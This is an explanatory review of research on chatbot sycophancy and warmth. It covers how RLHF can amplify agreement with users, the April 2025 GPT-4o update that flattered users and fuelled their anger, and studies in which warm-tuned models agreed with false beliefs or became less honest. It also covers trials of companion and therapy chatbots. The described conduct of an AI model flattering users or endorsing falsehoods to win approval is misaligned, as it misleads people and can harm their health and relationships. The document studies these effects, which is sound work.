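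## Warmth, accuracy and agreement with the user, from 2023

Developers measure people's approval of models and also train models on it. A chatbot can win approval by understanding users, but also through *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with them or flattering them at the expense of truth or of their interests. Empathy doesn't require sycophancy. The man with the tight chest would probably have liked two sentences in the soothing reply. One said that his dread of the hospital made sense, which validated a feeling. The other said that he knew his own body, which endorsed his judgement and gave him a reason to stay at home.

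### How approval becomes a training signal

Many developers train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to build a *reward model*, a program that can score any reply. They then adjust the chatbot to write high-scoring replies more often, with a penalty that limits how far it moves from its original behaviour.

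Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias among the raters passes through these steps. A common type of reward model assumes that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that raters prefer the reply that agrees over the reply that corrects the user 60% of the time. To fit those choices, the reward model has to score the agreeing reply about 0.41 higher. If all agreeing replies share one score and all corrections another, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

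new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

Here β stands for how hard the developers push for high scores. With these invented numbers, a model that originally agreed with the false belief in 20% of its replies would end up as follows:

| Training pressure (β) | Replies that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 65% |

Raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every row, but strong enough training makes agreement the model's usual behaviour. Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts has a similar effect. If the reward model always scores agreement higher, a chatbot that writes four drafts and sends the top one will agree 59% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the four agrees.

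Shapira and colleagues' result also shows that training adds little sycophancy if the model almost never endorses the false belief to begin with, because training can only amplify what a model already does. But when training optimizes strongly for high scores, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy, even if corrections score higher on average.

Real raters seem more likely to prefer replies that match the user's views, according to earlier research on existing preference data that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises. In Shapira and colleagues' own experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and the models' behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a calculated penalty from the reward for agreement to stop training from adding sycophancy, but this doesn't remove any that the model had before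 training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a similar case in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

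In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

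OpenAI's checks also missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

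This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. It contains no figures, and because the update combined several changes, outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed. The failure of the user trial is easier to explain. OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to check the result, so the check was likely to miss this kind of error. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to hold back models with behaviour problems even when users like them, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

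### Flattery in a quarrel

Researchers can check whether a model has agreed with a false claim, but a quarrel between friends has no correct answer to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms the user personally, including their actions and self-image. A model can do this while contradicting the user, for instance by telling someone who fears they did wrong that they did what was right for them.

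Their main score is the *action endorsement rate*:

endorsement rate = replies that explicitly affirm the user's action / (replies that explicitly affirm it + replies that explicitly don't)

A model judge sorted most of the replies. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies and those that only implied approval, because the judge could not reliably tell the two apart. They tested 11 models. A 2025 preprint of the same title lists them by name, and the newest is GPT-5.

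| Material | Human endorsement | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 48% "more than humans" |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions | – | 47% |

The "48% more" appears to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The same chart gives a difference of 51% from a human rate of zero, and a relative increase from zero is undefined.

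The rate for the advice requests describes fewer than a third of a typical model's answers, because only 885 took an explicit side. Counting the other replies in various ways did not change the overall pattern. For the Reddit posts, the human rate is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts where the verdict went against the author. The models had to answer with only a verdict, so random answers would have favoured the author half the time. The gap on the advice requests is therefore better evidence that models lean towards the user.

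Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit in which readers had blamed the poster. They read an AI-written reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on scales of up to 7.

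| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the responder's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

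People who had read a flattering reply were less willing to repair the dispute by apologising, doing something to improve matters, or changing their own behaviour, yet they rated the reply more highly. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical reply. A developer who trained a model on these quality ratings would be training it to take the user's side.

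In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied tone, making half the replies sound like a close friend and half like a machine while keeping the content the same. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, so the harm came from what the replies endorsed rather than their warmth. In the second experiment, participants gave higher ratings to replies they believed a human had written, in line with the label effect, but flattery swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

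In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with critical ones and left out neutral replies because people often took them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical replies making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. This matters most in the live chats, which were deliberately about ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, so always blaming the user would be unfair too. The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation, and wanting to use a chatbot again doesn't show that someone will depend on it for weeks.

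### Five models trained to be warm

Cheng and colleagues prepared their replies in advance, so they could change the tone and keep the content the same. Training a model to sound warmer may also change the content of its replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it does in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They defined warmth as the degree to which replies lead users to infer good intentions.

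Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. They balanced the sample between factual questions, advice, creative writing, technical help, refusals and other conversations. They told GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts, and checked 50 of the rewrites. They then fine-tuned five models on the warm conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They asked each model the same questions before and after this training.

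| Test | What it asks | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as a relative might ask them | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Requests to promote conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test, so the average relative increase was about 60%. The article's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which must describe particular models or conditions, since it is higher than any of the four averages.

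Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 points. People who are sad are also among those most likely to want a sympathetic chatbot. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down thinks the Earth is flat. The original model says it's a sphere, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees with the user.

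Several other things might have caused the errors, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks:

- **General ability:** The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and on mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- **Length:** The warm models wrote shorter replies (734 characters against 877), and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
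- **Cold training:** The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations, rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. The results ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of comparisons.
- **Prompting:** Simply instructing three of the models to be warm, without any training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but by less and not in every test. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when the user had stated a wrong belief.

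The cold training is the most important of these checks because it shows that the rewritten style matters when the conversations are the same. The comparison is less well controlled for GPT-4o because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate in its cold training, so each example changed the model less.

### A control with the tone left alone

Cold rewriting is not a neutral baseline, because practice in giving direct, concise answers might make a model more accurate, which could hide harm done by the fine-tuning itself. To check for this, researchers need to train a model on the same conversations with the original replies unchanged, as Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*.

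Shi and colleagues built a larger ShareGPT sample of 15,870 conversations and made three versions of it. The first kept the original replies. For the second, they used Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions to make every reply warm. For the third, they matched the tone to the subject: direct for facts and mathematics, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for personal troubles. They trained three small models on each version and tested them on 11 datasets, which also covered areas such as coding, sycophancy and counselling.

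The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, three of the tests Ibrahim and colleagues had used.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | −4.3 | −5.7 | −9.0 |
| All replies warm | −6.0 | −6.3 | −5.3 |
| Tone matched to subject | −3.7 | −5.7 | −8.0 |

Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on warm ones, by an average of 6.3 points compared with 5.9. On a test of school mathematics, Llama's score fell 14 points after training on the original replies but rose 2 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT consists of long, rambling chats, and a model trained on them may get worse at answering single factual questions, whatever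 the tone of the replies.

The average depends heavily on DeepSeek. The other two models lost slightly more with warm replies than with the originals, but the differences, 1.7 and 0.7 points, are too small to mean much.

Shi and colleagues then reduced the mismatch by training the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, some of them from the tests' own practice questions. The answers in these examples were either uniformly warm or had a matched tone. Uniform warmth now lowered scores on the same three accuracy tests by only about 0.6 points on average. This is good evidence that a model can learn to be warm without losing factual knowledge.

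Shi and colleagues found different results for honesty, which they measured with MASK. This test pressures a model to say something false, for instance by asking for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax, and then checks whether the reply contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true. The percentages below show how often each model stayed honest.

| Model | Before training | All replies warm | Tone matched to subject |
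|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, by 9 to 23 points, and matched tone did better in each. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller differences could be partly due to chance, but all the differences are in the same direction. These runs had no version with the tone unchanged, so they can't separate the effect of warmth from that of other features of the training. The difference between the two tones is easier to interpret because both versions used the same user messages.

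Matching the tone was no better than uniform warmth on TruthfulQA, and Llama's score for writing code fell by 11 points. With tone matching, Llama resisted agreeing with a user's stated opinion 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%, but it still agreed with the user about nine times out of ten.

In a small additional experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward another model, Qwen2.5-7B, mainly for empathy. Its score for empathy in counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but here too the model got worse in other ways, with its accuracy on TriviaQA and its honesty on MASK each falling by about 6 points. These results come from a single run.

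### Whether the scores measured empathy

Ibrahim and colleagues tracked warmth with an automatic score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, an old language model, to calculate whether a text is more likely to follow phrases such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues doubted that the score captures empathy, and built the Empathy Preference Benchmark to compare such scores with people's judgements.

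The benchmark has about 1,000 cases. For each question, language models wrote an empathetic reply, a colder reply with similar content and length, and a short neutral one. Participants rated replies one at a time, from 1 to 5, and never saw two versions of the same case. Shi and colleagues then checked how often each automatic evaluator ranked a pair of replies in the same order as the human ratings did.

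| Evaluator | Empathetic or colder reply, similar length | Empathetic or short neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 57% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 60% | 99.7% |
| A classifier that Shi and colleagues trained | 61% | 91% |
| SocioT Warmth | 51% | 12% |

The model judges almost always agreed with people when one reply was both longer and kinder, but did little better than chance when the replies were similar in length. This is partly because Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements, and people may have seen little difference between some of the replies. Even so, a high agreement rate on easy pairs is a poor guide to how well a judge can recognise empathy.

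SocioT Warmth usually gave the short neutral reply the highest score, so it is a bad measure of empathy. This doesn't overturn Ibrahim and colleagues' result, because they were measuring warmth, which overlaps with empathy but isn't the same. They also had people confirm that the trained models' replies seemed warmer than the original models' replies.

### How the two studies fit together

Ibrahim and colleagues used cold models as a control, which showed that style affects accuracy when the conversations are the same. Shi and colleagues' control, the untouched replies, showed that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy even when the style stays the same. Both can be true, and without the second control, researchers may attribute to warmth some harm that any fine-tuning would have caused.

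It's less clear that general forgetting explains the losses in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, because their training was much lighter. Shi and colleagues' collection was ten times as large. Ibrahim and colleagues went through theirs twice, but Shi and colleagues' models still saw about five times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate used for the open models in the earlier study. The heavier training damaged skills unrelated to tone. DeepSeek lost 27 points in mathematics when trained on the original replies, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their mathematical ability but still gave more wrong answers to factual questions.

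Shi and colleagues' own prompting experiments are further evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy. Distribution shift can't explain these results, because a prompt doesn't retrain a model. With the warm instructions from the earlier study, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1 and 2 points on those tests, but fell from 73% to 62% on TriviaQA. These drops may exaggerate the effect of warmth, because the comparison prompt told the models to focus on accuracy, and TriviaQA requires exact wording that a chatty answer can miss. The same warm prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because detailed instructions of any kind helped a weak model organise its work.

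The title of Shi and colleagues' paper therefore overstates the case that empathy isn't responsible, although their control was badly needed. Together, the two studies support the narrower claim that making a model warm in every situation can make it less accurate or less honest, by an amount that varies greatly with the model, the training data and the test. The loss doesn't seem inevitable, since uniform warmth barely reduced accuracy when the training data resembled the tests, and matching tone to the subject reduced the harm to honesty. Retraining Ibrahim and colleagues' five models on the same 1,617 conversations, with the replies unaltered, could settle how much of the original 7.43 points came from warmth.

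### Newer models and the role of a friend

Neither study of warmth training included a recent flagship model. The most capable model that Ibrahim and colleagues trained was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and Shi and colleagues warn that their results for small models may not apply to larger ones. A more capable model might answer more factual questions correctly but still agree with a sad user's mistaken claim, so better scores on ordinary tests would not show whether the problem persists.

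Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine somewhat newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added a short description of an invented user's age, background and personality to each message, rather than training the models to be warm. A model judge compared the replies with ones written without the description, scoring emotional validation separately from whether the tested model accepted the user's beliefs and framing of the problem.

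The descriptions generally made the replies more validating, but the effect on agreement depended on the model's role. When users asked for personal advice, the models became more likely to challenge how users had framed the problem. When the models judged users' conduct in disputes from Reddit, they validated users more but were no more likely to accept their framing. In debates, where the models acted as the user's equal, they became more open to the user's position.

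Kelley and Riedl also staged ten-round debates with the same large model, Qwen3 235B, on both sides. The defending side abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experience than when the opponent made generic objections. Companion apps put the chatbot in a similar role, as a friend who knows the user's history, and their users can argue from their own experience.

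## Effects on users over weeks of use, trials from 2025

To measure whether a chatbot benefits its users, researchers have to assign people to different chatbots at random, so that the groups start out alike on average. Comparing heavy users with light users isn't enough, because loneliness may lead people to use chatbots in the first place. Researchers also have to follow people over time and record outcomes other than liking, such as symptoms, time spent with friends or steps walked, because a rating given at the end of a chat can't show whether the chat did the user any good a month later. The trial of the exercise coach Laura did all this in 2005, and from 2025 several teams did it with language models.

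A trial that compares two chatbots can show which works better, but it also needs a group without a chatbot to show whether either is better than using none.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

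Participants filled in four questionnaires, which covered loneliness, how much they socialised with family and friends, *emotional dependence* (distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it), and compulsive use with harmful consequences.

By the end of the trial, participants were on average very slightly less lonely, but they socialised very slightly less. The trial cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused the changes.

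Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, though one averaged almost 28. At the end of the month, those who used it more were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the same trial, the changes in socialising and dependence were clearest among the heaviest users. Across all participants, the correlation between time spent and change in socialising was −0.22, so differences in use account for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

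This is the trial's most quoted result, but it doesn't come from a randomised comparison, because participants chose how long to talk. Those who socialised less at the start also used ChatGPT slightly more. Adjusting for starting scores helps account for that difference, but not for events during the month, such as a break-up in the second week that could make someone both lonelier and more talkative.

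The study randomly assigned people to text or voice, but its analysis weakens the comparison by holding time of use constant. In that analysis, people in both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group, though the differences were small and shrank with heavier use. The voices also increased time of use, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. The analysis therefore leaves out part of the voices' effect, and someone deciding whether to switch on voice mode would want to know all of it.

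An automatic classifier labelled 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's, but the three also differed in sound, personality and the subjects people raised, so differences in their effects can't be attributed to empathy alone. Participants' impressions are more suggestive. Those who thought the chatbot recognised their negative feelings and showed concern socialised more with people at the end, while those who thought it shared their feelings were more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues offer these correlations only as hypotheses to test, but they are a reason to score the parts of empathy separately.

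Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, but only 39% completed the trial, so the results may be missing those who found daily chats tiresome or upsetting.

### ChatGPT use outside the trial

Trial participants talk to a chatbot partly because they are paid to, so Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use in a separate analysis with no random assignment. They used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection, without any person reading the conversations. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for up to three months.

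Even among these heavy users, nearly every sign appeared in fewer than 1% of most people's conversations, but a small group showed some signs in more than half of theirs. Over time, emotional conversations held steady or became less frequent for most users and increased for a few. An average over all users could easily hide serious effects on the small group.

The analysis can't establish how ChatGPT affected users. Survey respondents who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it, but they may have already seen it as a friend before those conversations or come to see it as one through them. Phang and colleagues also had no information about events in users' lives that might explain a change.

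### One exercise coach with three levels of empathy

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, set out to vary empathy itself. They used GPT-4o to build a WhatsApp coach that helped inactive people walk more. All three versions of the coach planned activities, remembered earlier conversations and offered short exercises to reduce stress.

The non-empathic version had instructions not to express empathy, while the standard version had instructions to express it but no guidance on how. The empathic version added a module based on how health professionals answer patients. When a user wrote something like "I could have done better", the module classified it as negative self-judgement, picked a response that professionals often give, such as praise for the user's progress, and told GPT-4o to include it.

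Participants talked to the coach every 48 hours for six weeks. They changed version each week and were each meant to use every version twice, in one of three orders. Comparing people with themselves is sensible in a small study, because some people walk far more than others regardless of the coaching, but one week's coaching may still have an effect in the next.

Of the 33 people who began the study, 16 left before trying all three versions, and the researchers excluded four more because of incomplete surveys or a faulty set-up. That left 13 people, ten of them women, nearly all in their twenties.

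| Measure | Non-empathic | Standard | Empathic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily steps, as reported by users | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Users' rating of the coach as empathetic | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Users' rating of help with stress | 3.72 | 3.36 | 3.22 |
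| Change in daily steps within a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Change in intention within a week | −0.25 | −0.13 | +0.15 |

None of the differences between versions in this table was statistically significant. Steps rose by about 69 for each day of the six-week study, whichever version people used. Every group had a coach, so it's impossible to say whether the coach caused the increase. The participants had volunteered because they wanted to be more active, and they had to report their steps every two days. One said they felt pressure to do something because they knew the coach would ask again.

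The claim that empathy helped rests mainly on trends over time. The daily change in users' intention to follow the advice was 0.011 points higher with the empathic coach than with the non-empathic one (p = 0.031), and the difference in confidence was the same (p = 0.047). Li and colleagues describe this as faster improvement, but intention may not have improved. They report that it fell by 0.09 points a day, which can't be right, because over six weeks it would fall by nearly the whole five-point scale. If the figure should be 0.009, intention fell slightly with the non-empathic coach and stayed level with the empathic one.

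Li and colleagues also looked at which version people had used last before dropping out. Of the 18 who did not finish, nine had last used the non-empathic version, six the standard one and three the empathic one. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four.

Many participants did not notice that the coach's empathy changed from week to week, and some rated the non-empathic version as the most empathetic. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 237 of the conversations with the EPITOME scheme, the non-empathic version scored significantly lower on all three mechanisms. The other two versions did not differ significantly, so the study mostly compared a coach with some empathy to one with very little.

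Li and colleagues think a warm tone can influence people who aren't paying attention to it. Their participants weren't looking for empathy in an exercise coach, and most people who filled in the recruitment survey preferred a direct one. Conversations with more emotional warmth also received slightly higher ratings for usefulness (a correlation of 0.25), although keen users may have prompted warmer replies.

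Another explanation is that the versions did not differ in their effects and the two significant trends are flukes. That is quite possible with 13 people, many outcomes and p-values just under 0.05. The empathic version also tended to ask more questions and prolong the conversation, so extra attention could account for any benefit. If a larger trial confirmed the result, it would show that users' ratings of empathy can fail to reflect something that helps them. Laura's trial did not show this weakness, since users there liked the warmer coach better but exercised no more.

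### Therabot and the waiting list

The clearest improvements came from Therabot, a chatbot built to treat mental illness. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained it on conversations based on established methods of psychotherapy. According to the summary of their trial, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, they randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

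Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, since people tend to volunteer when they feel at their worst. But for all three conditions, Therabot's users improved more than the people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

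Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average and rated their therapeutic alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with in-person therapists, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Jacobson, who led the research, compared the results to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy, but the trial didn't test that because nobody in it saw a therapist. *Blocking the Reflection* mentions the use of a waiting list as the comparison group as a possible criticism. The criticism is fair because people on a waiting list get no attention and know they are missing out, so almost any sympathetic daily contact might produce better results.

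The trial also cannot show what empathy contributed, because Therabot, like Woebot, combined it with therapeutic techniques, reminders and constant availability. The Dartmouth researchers warn that such systems can be dangerous in a crisis without a clinician's supervision.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, on companionship, and reported it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They recruited 2,028 adults representative of the UK population to talk to a version of the language model Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

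The researchers changed the model's behaviour with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to its internal calculations as it writes. Adding the vector made the model's replies relationship-seeking, with humour, displays of emotion, personal disclosures and interest in the user's life. Subtracting it made them cold and formal. The researchers tested five strengths of the vector. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier chats.

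The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first six outcomes are in points on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
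| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 (not significant) |

People felt more understood by the relationship-seeking versions, but the trial detected no effect on their emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a tiny average difference (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). People did feel a little more cheerful straight after each conversation with these versions, but this advantage faded over the month.

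In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the colder ones more. But sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

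Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to like the model less but felt sadder about parting from it. Liking and sadness could each rise or fall, giving four possible combinations, so about a quarter of people would have fallen into this group if both trends had been pure noise. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more fell into this group. Among those who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. These are signs of attachment in the general population, and the researchers did not diagnose anyone with an addiction.

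Users became most attached at a moderate dose, and the highest dose put them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was closer to the moderate dose than to any other they tested.

People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. The emotional group fared about the same as these people, and the political group slightly better. The difference may therefore reflect a missed benefit more than harm from the emotional conversations, although the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies.

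Relationship-seeking overlaps with empathy but includes much else, such as jokes and invented experiences, so this trial doesn't isolate empathy either. It also compares chatbots with one another. Its participants were ordinary adults, many without serious symptoms to relieve, which may be why it found no improvement comparable to Therabot's.

### Three more trials from 2026

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a chatbot affirms people for weeks. Ibrahim and Hafner had also worked on the warmth-training experiments. In the new study, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal dilemmas over three weeks or used no chatbot. One version of the chatbot agreed with people, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. All three had the same instructions on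 tone, so the researchers varied affirmation, not empathy as such.

People felt most understood by the affirming version, and increasingly so, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. They did not feel any more understood by other people. They spent as much time with others as users of the neutral version did, but reported less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose dilemmas in which users were considering something unwise, where uncritical support is most likely to matter. Still, users rated the affirming chatbot highest throughout, and those ratings could not have shown how satisfied they were with their friends and family.

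In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships for five days. Some versions used personal information from a survey or from earlier conversations, and one used none. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. A developer who saw closeness grow after adding a memory feature could therefore mistake the effect of repeated use for an effect of the feature. The researchers did not vary empathy. In a pilot, they noticed the model making conversations more emotional, so they instructed every version not to do this.

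*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of the wellbeing app Flourish at several universities, found benefits for students' positive mood, loneliness and sense of belonging. The effects on loneliness and belonging were tiny, with standardised coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04, and the trial did not separate the effect of the app's empathy from that of its other features.

### The argument from alignment myopia

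Developers could not have learned most of this from the feedback they usually train on. The central argument of *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) is that training rewards what people prefer at the moment they read a reply. Raters can reward relief, validation and comfort because they feel them immediately. Dependence, or a lower tolerance for the friction of ordinary friendships, would take weeks or months to develop, so it would hardly affect their ratings. Training on such feedback could therefore favour replies that soothe people now but harm them later.

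Denton and colleagues want developers to train and test models on evidence from whole conversations and months of use. They admit this is hard. Diaries and repeated surveys are slow, users' lives change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, and the results usually arrive after a model has been built. Someone also has to decide what counts as being better off when users disagree with the researchers or with one another.

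There is good evidence for the first half of the argument, that immediate approval is a poor guide to later approval. Anyone who chose between Kirk and colleagues' models after one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of the relationship-seeking ones nearly threefold. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried all three styles of chatbot, and 54.6% chose the affirming one, typically because they felt it understood them best and not because its advice was more useful.

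The second half, that the later effects are harmful, has much weaker support. Denton and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues' trial as evidence that chatbots contribute to long-term social withdrawal and loneliness, but the trial lasted four weeks, and the link it found between heavy use and loneliness didn't come from random assignment. Kirk and colleagues found more attachment without worse health. Ibrahim and colleagues found slightly lower satisfaction without any withdrawal. Therabot's users felt a bond and their symptoms improved. These trials were too short to rule out the slow decline that Denton and colleagues fear, but no such decline appeared in any of them.

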